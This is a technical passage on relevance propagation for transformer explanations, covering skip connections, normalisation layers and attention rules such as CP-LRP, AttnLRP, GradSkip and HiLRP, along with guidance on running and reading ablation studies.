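A transformer block usually has two residual additions, one after attention and one after the feed-forward layer. A vision transformer with 12 blocks therefore has 24, and splitting relevance equally at each one would leave 1/16,777,216 of it on the path through every skip connection.

The additions also affect which parts of the image or text receive relevance. The shortcut and the feed-forward layer keep relevance at the same token, while attention can move it to other tokens. The split after attention therefore directly determines how much relevance stays at a token. The split after the feed-forward layer affects the token map only indirectly, through the components of the token's vector that carry relevance further back.

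The final stream is the sum of the original embedding and each layer's output. With a proportional split, each term's share is the same whether the method divides the sum in one step or one addition at a time. Equal splits and splits by absolute size don't have this property. Suppose the stream starts at 5 and two layers add −4 and 1, in either order, to give 2. The incoming relevance is 1.

| Split | Order of additions | Share of 5 | Share of −4 | Share of 1 |
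|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −4, then 1 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | 1, then −4 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Equal | −4, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 1, then −4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| By absolute size | −4, then 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| By absolute size | 1, then −4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Equal splits always give half of the relevance to the last layer that adds its output to the sum. In a real transformer, later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so they can't be reordered freely. The example still shows that these two splits depend on a term's position in the sum as well as its value.

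The coefficients that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use in place of gradients make the proportional split easy to compute. If the relevance of y is y · c, then x receives (x/y) · y · c = x · c. Every term in the stream has the same coefficient as the sum, so there is no need to divide by y. This is especially useful in transformers, where no ReLU follows the addition and later layers can use components of the stream that are negative or close to zero. In most transformers a normalisation layer comes next, and the coefficient stays stable only if that layer has a suitable rule.

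#### GradSkip

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, criticise fixed rules for skip connections and instead calculate the split from each image. Their method, GradSkip, works with whole tokens, and its scores are never negative. It spreads attention's share of the relevance over the tokens according to weighted attention maps and leaves the rest where it is.

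Let O^l be the output of block l, O^(l−1) the output of the block before it, and ∇ the gradient with respect to O^l. The share for attention is

β = Σ |∇ · O^l| / Σ (|∇ · O^l| + |∇ · O^(l−1)|)

The sums run over all tokens and all components of their vectors. The shortcut receives 1 − β. Buratti and colleagues intend blocks that barely change their input to send most relevance through the shortcut. As printed, however, the formula doesn't do this, because O^l already includes what the shortcut carried. For a single component with x = 5, it gives:

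| Block adds | Block output | β | Block's share by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A block that adds nothing to the stream gets half of the relevance, and a block that erases the stream gets none. If O^l in the formula were replaced with the amount the block adds, the result would be the split by absolute size for a single component. The software may do this, since the text describes the first term as the impact of the main path.

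Buratti and colleagues point out that a block can leave some tokens nearly unchanged and transform others strongly, but the split doesn't capture this difference. β varies with the image and the layer but is the same for all tokens in a block. A final step rescales each layer's relevance to keep the total constant. This step changes almost nothing because the attention shares for each token already sum to 1, as do the shares of the two paths.

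GradSkip scored high on faithfulness when Buratti and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using insertion minus deletion with several kinds of replacement. The results below use the average colour as the replacement and include the computation for one attribution on ViT-Base. MUTEX builds masks from the attention maps and tests them on the model.

| Method | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | Billions of operations |
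|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.47 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1,003 |
| PA-LRP | 0.32 | 0.35 | 68 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.31 | 67 |

GradSkip clearly beat the two LRP methods with almost the same amount of computation, and it slightly beat a method that needs 14 times as much. Black and random replacements gave similar results for the LRP methods, so GradSkip's advantage over them doesn't depend on which of the two replacements is used.

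GradSkip's results may have little to do with the skip connection. GradSkip also weights each attention head by its gradients and by how concentrated its attention is, and the ablation experiments vary only this weighting. Using concentration alone lowered the ViT-Base score from 0.45 to 0.33, using gradients alone lowered it to 0.35, and keeping heads with weak gradients lowered it to 0.37. No experiment replaced β with a fixed 0.5 while leaving the head weights unchanged. That comparison would take little compute and would directly test the claim that an adaptive split is better than a fixed one.

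The scores at the chosen settings are identical in the parameter search and the main comparison, which suggests that Buratti and colleagues tuned and tested GradSkip on the same images. They tuned the competing methods too, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but testing on new images would give a better estimate of the difference between the methods.

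## Propagating through normalisation layers and attention

Normalisation layers shift and rescale activations to keep them in a similar range throughout the network. BatchNorm and LayerNorm use nearly the same formula, but users can remove only BatchNorm before propagation starts. LayerNorm needs its own propagation rule, and so does attention, which moves information between the tokens of a transformer.

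### Merging BatchNorm into its neighbour

During training, BatchNorm computes the mean and variance of each channel over a batch of examples. After training it uses stored averages, so it applies the same operation to every input:

y = s(z − μ) + t

Here z is the output of the preceding linear or convolutional layer and μ is the stored mean. The factor s is a learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation, and t is a learned shift. If z = Σ_i x_i w_i + b, then

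y = Σ_i x_i (s w_i) + s(b − μ) + t

A single layer with weights s w_i and bias s(b − μ) + t computes the same output. Replacing the pair with this layer is a form of canonisation, which means rewriting a network as an equivalent one that contains only layers the propagation rules cover.

LRP-0 gives the same input scores whether or not BatchNorm is merged into the preceding linear layer, as long as the software treats BatchNorm as a linear layer with a bias. If the software passes relevance through BatchNorm unchanged, the scores can be badly wrong. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to z, so z is 0.1, and BatchNorm adds 1.9 to give y = 2 with relevance 2. In the merged layer, LRP-0 divides the relevance by y, which is 2, and gives the inputs [5, −4.9] and the bias 1.9. If the layers are separate and relevance passes through unchanged, z receives all the relevance, and LRP-0 divides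 it by 0.1 and gives the inputs [100, −98].

Merging also matters for rules that depend on the sign of a contribution, because BatchNorm's learned scale can be negative. If the contributions are 3 and −5 and BatchNorm multiplies their total of −2 by −1, then y = 2, and the second input raised y while the first lowered it. The z+ rule gives all the relevance to the second input when applied to the merged weights, but to the first when applied to the original weights.

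A BatchNorm layer that directly follows a linear layer merges into it. If there is a ReLU between them, BatchNorm can merge into the next linear layer instead, although zero padding then makes the result inexact at the edges of an image. DenseNet feeds one convolution's output to several BatchNorm layers with different statistics, so it needs a more complicated rewrite. Anyone reporting an attribution should state whether they merged the layers.

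### LayerNorm and the collapse of relevance

LayerNorm computes its mean and variance from the current input, usually over the components of one token's vector:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(ε + Var)

After normalising, the layer applies a learned scale and shift, which ordinary rules can handle. The ε in the divisor is part of the network and is unrelated to the stabiliser in LRP-ε. The divisor changes with every input, so no fixed weights can replace the layer.

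Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated what gradient × input does at this layer:

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · Σ_i R(y_i)

The sum of gradient × input measures how the output responds when all inputs grow by the same percentage. LayerNorm cancels such growth because the standard deviation and each input's deviation from the mean grow by that same percentage. The sum is therefore zero, apart from the effect of ε. With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.00001 of the total relevance remains.

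The vector (3, 3, 1, 1) has mean 2 and variance 1, so LayerNorm turns it into y = (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose the output is 3y_1 + y_2, which equals 4 here. The calculations in the table leave out ε.

| Treatment of LayerNorm | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | [3, −3, 0, 0] | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | [6, 0, −1, −1] | 4 |
| Relevance passed through unchanged | [3, 1, 0, 0] | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, for comparison | [5.84, 0.33, 0.15, 0.15] | 6.47 |

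Users normally score a token by adding up the scores of its vector's components, and under gradient × input that sum is zero here. The individual scores can still be large, so a heatmap of them may look normal.

Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor as a constant during propagation. LayerNorm then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so LRP-0 conserves relevance through them. In the example, this also brings the first two scores close to the leave-one-out scores.

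Treating the divisor as constant is still an approximation. It gives the third and fourth components −1 each because they raise the mean that LayerNorm subtracts from the others. Setting one of them to zero lowers the mean but also increases the variance, and the two effects nearly cancel. The rule includes only the first effect because it holds the variance constant.

### What attention computes

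An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update a token, the layer scores every token by taking the dot product of its key with the query of the token being updated. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

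Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with scores of 1.1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 2 and 6, the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

Each term in this sum is the product of a weight and a value, which both depend on the input. As at Mamba's gate, gradient × input counts this product twice. The weights receive 3 and the values receive another 3, although the output is only 3. The scores are products of queries and keys, so the same double counting happens again one step further back.

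Softmax causes a different problem because its output isn't proportional to its input. Two scores of zero produce weights of 0.5 each. The weights also sum to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights. Raising the first score in the example moves weight from the value 6 to the value 2 and lowers the output, so that score should have negative relevance.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer in which the weights play the role of ordinary network weights, and LRP-0 applies:

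R_i = Σ_j (x_i p_ij / Σ_k x_k p_kj) · R_j

Here p_ij is the weight of token i in the output for token j. Later papers use the name conservative propagation, or CP-LRP, for this rule together with treating the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant.

CP-LRP sends all relevance through the values and none through the queries and keys. If a word in a question only determines which part of a document an attention head attends to, the word gets no relevance through that head. It can still receive some through other heads or skip connections.

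Ali and colleagues tested the method on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. One test started with placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, the area under this curve was 0.847 for gradient × input and 0.908 for CP-LRP. The difference was smaller on the longer IMDB reviews, where the areas were 0.920 and 0.939. CP-LRP was better on all nine datasets, both in this test and in one that removed the least relevant features first. Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule.

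These results also show that gradient × input can rank tokens quite well without conserving relevance. On a digit dataset, its summed relevance was almost anticorrelated with the network's output, yet it scored 0.942 on the restoration test, compared with 0.948 for CP-LRP.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to attribute the queries and keys as well. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For the softmax it uses

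R(s_i) = s_i · (R_i − a_i Σ_k R_k)

where s_i is a score, a_i the resulting attention weight and R_i the relevance of that weight. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which makes it the same as gradient × input for this one step. A hidden bias absorbs the remaining relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by pointing out that softmax gives non-zero outputs for zero inputs.

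The example shows how the methods divide the output of 3:

| Method | Values | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1.65 | 1.35 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.41 | 1.09 |
| Equal split, softmax passes relevance unchanged | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Within a head, AttnLRP is the ordinary gradient calculation with a factor of 1/2 on the path through the values and 1/4 on the paths through the queries and keys. CP-LRP uses a factor of 1 for the values and 0 for the queries and keys. A route through the values of four attention layers therefore counts for 1/16 as much in AttnLRP as in CP-LRP, while a route along the skip connections counts the same in both. The choice of method affects how much relevance stays at its own token, as well as whether queries and keys receive any.

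The rule in the last row of the table conserves relevance but fails in practice. It assigns relevance of 0.75 to the second score, which is 0, and the next step divides that relevance by 0 plus a tiny stabiliser. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers passed relevance through softmax unchanged, and others spread the bias evenly over the scores. In one question-answering example, Achtibat and colleagues found relevance values of up to about 10¹⁵ with these approaches, compared with at most 4 for CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The heatmaps with these very large values looked like random noise.

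#### Results from 2024

Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, where a larger area is better. Gradient-weighted rollout weights each layer's attention maps by their gradients, then multiplies the maps of successive layers.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
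| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP used LRP-γ in the vision transformer's linear layers and LRP-ε in the language model. On the vision transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the rule for attention. Switching CP-LRP from LRP-ε to LRP-γ more than doubled its score, while replacing CP-LRP with AttnLRP added only 2%. Achtibat and colleagues recommend CP-LRP's treatment of softmax for standard vision transformers when speed is a priority, and they list the need to tune γ as a limitation.

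The difference between the attention rules was larger in language models. In another test, the models answered questions about a passage, and the researchers checked whether the token with the highest relevance was part of the annotated answer. For Flan-T5-XL, it was in 91% of cases with CP-LRP and 94% with AttnLRP, compared with 50% and 96% for Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral has additional softmax functions that route each token to specialised subnetworks, as well as gates in those subnetworks, so its gap can't be attributed to the attention rules alone. The test also assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words.

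Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that contributed to predicting "Arctic" as the next word in a sentence about where ice bears live. After they switched that neuron off and amplified another related to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This intervention is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, but it covers only a few selected neurons.

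### Newer variants

#### RelP

In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared LRP coefficients with activation patching. They held the divisor constant in LayerNorm, used LRP-0 for linear layers, and passed relevance through activation functions unchanged. In models with gates, they gave each signal half the relevance. They applied no special rule to attention and let the ordinary gradient pass through it.

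The table gives correlations with activation patching for four of their eight models. The first number in each cell comes from ordinary gradients and the second from LRP coefficients.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
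| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

LRP did better than the ordinary gradient in every comparison across the eight models except for the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where the gradient was slightly better. LRP's correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gates, so their improvement must come from the rules for LayerNorm and activation functions. Those rules therefore help even when attention has no rule of its own. The experiment does not show whether CP-LRP's or AttnLRP's treatment of attention would have improved the correlations further.

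In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the internal features that make Pythia-70M match a verb to its subject. They selected features using 300 examples and tested them on 100 others by keeping only the selected features active. The LRP coefficients worked about as well as Integrated Gradients with ten steps, but required only one backward pass.

#### GradSkip

GradSkip, which Buratti and colleagues published in July 2026, uses attention maps directly instead of propagating relevance through each operation. Half of each attention head's weight comes from the gradients at the tokens the head attends to, and half from how concentrated its attention is. Heads whose gradient measure is below 25% of the layer's maximum lose the gradient half of their weight. GradSkip then averages the maps and scales the entries by the size of the gradients and activations. It has no separate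 steps for LayerNorm or the feed-forward layers.

The printed formula for GradSkip starts from the gradients at the image patches after the last block. The standard ViT classifies from a separate class token, so these gradients are zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. The software presumably starts elsewhere, and anyone reimplementing the method from the formulas would have to find out where.

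Buratti and colleagues also tested CP-LRP, which they call AH+LN. Whether it scored higher than AttnLRP depended on the replacement colour. On ViT-Base, with the average colour as the replacement, CP-LRP scored 0.26 for insertion minus deletion and AttnLRP scored 0.29. With black replacements, CP-LRP scored 0.28 and AttnLRP 0.26. The same reversal occurred on DeiT-Base and on a dataset of blood-cell images with both models.

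#### HiLRP

Many newer vision transformers differ from the original design. Swin limits attention to windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a cheaper linear form. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, published in September, reduce these designs to four types of operation:

| Operation | Example | Rule in HiLRP |
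|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Convolution, merging of patches | LRP-γ, usually with γ = 0.25 |
| Product of two signals | Attention weights times values | Hold one signal constant |
| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Shifting windows, splitting heads | Move relevance with its activation |

Patch merging concatenates four neighbouring vectors and applies a linear map, so it needs no new rule. If every operation conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them, and a user only has to assign each module of a new network to one of the four types. Some networks still need an extra rule, including MobileViT, whose normalisation covers the whole image.

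For attention, HiLRP uses CP-LRP's rule. On 200 images, this rule retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29. The small example above shows the same pattern, with AttnLRP retaining 1.09 out of 3. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that AttnLRP's map is not a proper decomposition of the class score. But they also found that AttnLRP's rule located objects better on ViT-B, and conservation alone doesn't show which map is more faithful.

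Nishankar and colleagues highlight a localisation result on EfficientViT, where HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 97% of images, compared with 55% for competing methods. They caution that on datasets with large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the image reaches almost the maximum score without using the image. The result shows that the competing methods did badly on EfficientViT, but it is weak evidence that HiLRP explains the prediction.

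A more informative test on Swin-T shifted images by whole windows. The network's internal activations changed only slightly, and HiLRP's maps moved with the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. This is good evidence of stability, which a faithful map needs, though a map that ignored the class could be stable too.

### Where the comparisons agree

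CP-LRP, AttnLRP, RelP and HiLRP all hold LayerNorm's divisor constant, and none of the newer results supports returning to the plain gradient there. Researchers disagree about how to handle attention. This table includes only comparisons in which the same researchers ran CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the same model and test. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Model or data | Test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Tested by |
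|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LeRF minus MoRF | 1.72 | 2.50 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, both with LRP-γ | LeRF minus MoRF | 6.06 | 6.19 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Short film reviews | LeRF minus MoRF | 0.79 | 0.83 | You and colleagues |
| Longer film reviews | LeRF minus MoRF | 6.75 | 6.36 | You and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, average colour | Insertion minus deletion | 0.26 | 0.29 | Buratti and colleagues |
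| ViT-Base, black | Insertion minus deletion | 0.28 | 0.26 | Buratti and colleagues |
| ViT-Base | Highest-scoring pixel on the object | 0.582 | 0.484 | Buratti and colleagues |

AttnLRP has a clear advantage on LLaMA 2, but neither method wins consistently on the other models. The localisation result from Buratti and colleagues contradicts the one from Nishankar and colleagues, who found AttnLRP's rule better on a similar vision transformer. A different rule in the linear layers could explain the disagreement, given how much that choice changed the 2024 results.

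Holding the attention weights constant seems better than using the ordinary gradient in vision transformers. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a method that held them constant scored 0.711 for localisation on ViT-B/16, but 0.624 when the gradient passed through the attention block instead. RelP's correlations aren't comparable with these scores, because they measure the effects of internal components in language models, not the ranking of inputs. GradSkip and HiLRP both appeared in 2026, and neither study tested the other's method.

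### LRP as a modified backward pass

Deep-learning software records the operations of a forward pass and then applies the chain rule backward to get gradients. A command such as PyTorch's `detach` marks a value as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Ali and colleagues use this to implement CP-LRP without writing propagation rules. They mark LayerNorm's divisor and the attention weights as constants, then compute ordinary gradient × input.

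The trick works because LRP-0 relevance is an activation times a coefficient, and the modified gradient is that coefficient. The output of the network doesn't change, only the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the corresponding changes for the main parts of a transformer:

| Part | What the software holds constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | The divisor | The layer becomes linear |
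| GELU, SiLU | The factor that multiplies the input | Relevance passes through unchanged |
| Attention under CP-LRP | The attention weights | Relevance follows the values |
| Gate | Half of the product | Each signal receives half |

For a gate with signals x and g, the software computes 0.5·x·g normally and adds a second 0.5·x·g that is treated as a constant during the backward pass. The sum is still x·g, but each signal's gradient is halved, which removes the double counting. LRP-γ is harder to implement because the backward pass has to use modified weights.

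CP-LRP can run faster than gradient × input because it skips part of the gradient calculation. On the short movie reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation for CP-LRP and 0.017 seconds for gradient × input. One backward pass also gives the relevance for every internal layer, which is the layer's activations multiplied by its modified gradients.

The software by Lee and Millan Arias applies rules to elementary operations. This avoids rewriting each model's layers, but someone still has to choose a rule for every kind of operation. The software normally passes relevance back through an operation only after that operation has received relevance from everything that used its output.

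#### Why equivalent code can give different scores

Two programs that nominally implement the same version of LRP can give different scores for the same network, even when their predictions are identical. One cause is a missing rule for activation functions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of CP-LRP used LRP rules only inside attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in feed-forward layers. The ordinary gradient then applies to those functions. If a GELU neuron's weighted inputs sum to 1, the gradient passes back 1.29 times the relevance the neuron received. If they sum to −1, it passes back about −0.53 times that relevance, so the sign changes. A program that includes the rule would pass back exactly the relevance received in both cases.

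The term "identity rule" is similarly ambiguous for LayerNorm. It can mean that relevance passes unchanged through the division only, or through the whole layer, including the subtraction of the mean. In the LayerNorm example, these readings give [6, 0, −1, −1] and [3, 1, 0, 0]. The token's total is 4 in both cases, so a conservation check wouldn't reveal the difference, but the components pass different amounts of relevance to the layers below. The two readings agree for RMSNorm because it doesn't subtract the mean.

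LRP-γ also varies between programs. HiLRP increases the influence of positive weights, whereas AttnLRP increases that of contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. In the earlier example, with contributions of 2 and −3 and γ = 0.5, HiLRP's denominator is 3 − 3 = 0 for positive inputs, apart from its stabiliser. AttnLRP's denominator is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, which gives shares of −0.8 and 1.8, so AttnLRP's version is safer in transformers.

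Some authors describe their code as equivalent to LRP up to a constant factor. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses relevance to identify which inputs influence a forecasting model, describes its modified gradient as equivalent to LRP-ε up to a separate rescaling for each layer. In a transformer, such rescaling can change the ranking of inputs, because it does not apply to relevance that flows through the skip connections.

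Nishankar and colleagues found that timm, a widely used library of image models, contains special versions of normalisation layers that don't inherit changes to the standard ones. If a user modifies only the standard LayerNorm, these layers keep their ordinary gradient and reduce each token's total relevance to zero. This failure is easy to miss because the program raises no error and the heatmap can still mark the object and pass a localisation test. HiLRP therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule. It also divides the total relevance at each stage by the output score, so that a sudden drop to zero shows where propagation failed.

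## Designing and reading an ablation study

New attribution methods usually change several things at once. absLRP, for example, combines a new denominator, a contrastive start, and its own treatment of skip connections and attention. If the full method scores higher than an older one, readers still don't know which change raised the score. An ablation study removes or replaces one part of the method and measures how the score changes.

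### How to run one

1. Fix the model, the inputs, the output to explain and the faithfulness metric.
2. Change one part of the method.
3. Retune the remaining parameters, with the same search budget for every version.
4. Score all versions on the same new inputs and compare them input by input.
5. Repeat the comparison on a second architecture and with a second metric.

Keeping the metric fixed includes keeping its random choices fixed. If a removal test fills patches with random colours, every version should get the same colours for the same photograph. The simplest way is to draw one image of random colours per photograph and fill the removed patches from it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends sharing random inputs because it makes the difference between two methods much less noisy.

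In step 2, the experimenter has to replace the denominator rather than delete it. Without a denominator, absLRP would multiply relevance by the raw contributions in every layer, and the scores would mostly reflect the size of the activations. The replacement determines what the experiment measures. Replacing |z_j| with the sum of positive contributions turns absLRP's rule into α1β0, so the experiment measures absLRP's gain over α1β0. Krishnamachari considers this kind of swap the most rigorous form of ablation when a part has a natural, simpler counterpart.

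Retuning γ matters because a value chosen for the full method may not suit a version with a different denominator. If γ is tuned only for the full method, the measured drop in performance includes the effect of a badly set γ. The right value also varies between networks. Nishankar and colleagues used γ = 0.25 almost everywhere but 0.05 in the convolutional layers of EfficientViT. On one EfficientViT model, total relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero, while on Swin and PVT-v2, two other vision transformers, relevance was conserved at every setting. An ablation at a single γ on EfficientViT would therefore partly measure the effect of γ.

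#### Comparing input by input

Some images are easier than others for every version of a method. Comparing the versions on each image removes this shared variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ABPC has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images for both versions, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.95. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.063. With 100 images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.006, but an analysis that ignores the pairing would put it at 0.028. Only the paired analysis would detect a gain of 0.02.

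Krishnamachari's rule of thumb is to use n ≈ 8s²/Δ² inputs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and Δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. With that many inputs, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of Δ. In the invented case, n is about 80.

Each image counts as one observation. A removal test with 196 steps on 100 images produces 19,600 outputs, but outputs from the same image depend on one another. Treating them as independent could make a confidence interval up to 14 times too narrow.

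A common paired test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. It assumes the differences are roughly symmetric around their centre. If they aren't, the sign test is safer, because it only counts how often each version scores better. Either way, the average difference and its confidence interval are more useful to readers than the p-value.

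A non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally good. Vukadin and colleagues say absLRP and contrastive LRP perform at the same level on ResNet-50, where the Wilcoxon test found no significant difference in GAE. To support that claim, they would need to choose a margin in advance, say 0.02, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero.

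A metric can also look useless if readers mistake the spread between images for the uncertainty of the average. Nishankar and colleagues reject Faithfulness Correlation, which measures how closely the summed scores of masked pixels track the change in output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and the scores for single images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23. Their benchmark used 100 images, so the standard error of an average is about 0.023, and the highest average is more than three standard errors above zero. The metric is weak on these models, but a paired comparison might still detect differences with it.

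#### A second architecture and a second metric

Which attribution method scores better can depend on the model, even within one study. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object more often than HiLRP's on ViT-B (78% of images against 70%), but less often on DeiT-B (84% against 90%). Each model was tested on only 100 images, so chance may account for part of these differences.

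One metric can also miss a serious fault. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Swin-B without rules for the operations that merge patches. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of images, compared with 96% for HiLRP, which has those rules, but the relevance at the input summed to about three times the class score. On PVT-v2 it summed to zero, yet the highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% of images. Measuring only localisation on Swin-B would have made the patch-merging rules seem unnecessary.

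Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Testing three parts on two networks with three metrics takes 18 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the 5% level even if no part had any effect. The usual remedies are to name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Suppose a method adds two parts to ordinary LRP, a normalised denominator and a rule for splitting relevance at skip connections. These ABPC scores are invented:

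| | No skip splitting | Skip splitting |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Normalisation | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Normalisation alone raises the score by 0.04, and skip splitting alone raises it by 0.06. But an ablation that starts from the full method and removes one part at a time shows almost no effect. The full method scores 0.35, compared with 0.36 without normalisation and 0.34 without skip splitting. Both parts therefore seem dispensable, although removing them together lowers the score to 0.30.

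This pattern would arise if the two parts fixed the same fault. For instance, relevance that grows inside a block gives the block too much weight compared with the shortcut. Normalising within the block and rescaling at the addition would both correct this, so whichever comes later would add little.

The interaction between the parts is the score with both, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither:

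0.35 − 0.34 − 0.36 + 0.30 = −0.05

Without an interaction, the gains would add up and the full method would reach 0.40. Calculating the interaction for each image and averaging the results allows a confidence interval to be computed, which is needed because the interaction combines the noise of four scores.

Results are just as misleading in the opposite case, where two parts help only when used together. Suppose the score is 0.30 with neither part, 0.30 with either one alone and 0.36 with both. Removing either part lowers the score by 0.06, and adding up the two losses gives 0.12, twice the actual gain. An experimenter who instead added each part separately to ordinary LRP would see no improvement and discard both.

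Adding parts one after another doesn't solve the problem, because the credit each part gets depends on the order. In the table, when normalisation is added first, it gets 0.04 and skip splitting gets 0.01 (0.35 − 0.34). When skip splitting is added first, it gets 0.06 and normalisation gets −0.01. Averaging over both orders gives the parts' Shapley values, 0.015 for normalisation and 0.035 for skip splitting, which add up to the total gain of 0.05. Shapley values divide the credit fairly but don't identify the best method, which here is skip splitting alone.

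Detecting interactions requires testing combinations. Testing every combination takes four versions for two components and 16 for four. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a smaller design for a coding agent with four optional components. It uses eight versions: one with no components, six with two, and one with all four. This design can separate each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, but it can't distinguish the interaction between any two components from the interaction between the other two.

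Two components in that study relied on the same validation tool, so the measured effect of one partly includes the effect of the other. Parts of a propagation rule can overlap similarly. A stabiliser and a normaliser both change the denominator, so anyone who switches one on and off in an experiment has to state how the other is set.

For attribution methods, testing every combination of components is usually feasible, since each combination needs one backward pass and one removal test per image. Retuning every version takes more computation. Interactions between components are common enough to justify testing all the combinations. In the ablation of CAGE, for example, normalisation helped with one base method and had no detectable effect with another.

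### What absLRP's ablation tested

Vukadin and colleagues tested three reduced versions of absLRP on ViT-Base. One stops at the image patches instead of continuing to the pixels. In each attention block, another sends relevance only through the values, and the last only through the queries and keys. The table shows GAE, with the change from the full method in brackets.

| Version | ImageNet | PascalVOC |
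|---|---|---|
| Full absLRP | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Patch-level scores | 0.041 (−45.3%) | 0.035 (−51.4%) |
| Values only | 0.064 (−14.7%) | 0.047 (−34.7%) |
| Queries and keys only | 0.037 (−50.7%) | 0.040 (−44.4%) |

Every reduced version scored lower on both datasets. Vukadin and colleagues conclude that relevance must pass through all of the transformer's operations to produce high-quality attributions. The experiment supports this for absLRP on one network and one metric, which they introduced in the same paper.

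Part of the loss at the patch level may come from the metric. GAE measures pixel importance with input times gradient, which gives every pixel its own value. A map with one score per patch can't match this detail, however well it ranks the patches. HiResCAM, the strongest competitor on this transformer, also works with patches, and it scored higher than patch-level absLRP on both ImageNet (0.047) and PascalVOC (0.045). absLRP's lead over HiResCAM therefore depends on pixel-level scores.

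The ablation also does not vary the parts that define the method. All four versions normalise by |z_j|, use the same rule at skip connections and start with negative relevance on the competing classes, so the results are no evidence that the normalising factor or the skip rule improves anything. To test the factor, Vukadin and colleagues would have to replace it and keep everything else the same, including the negative starting relevance.

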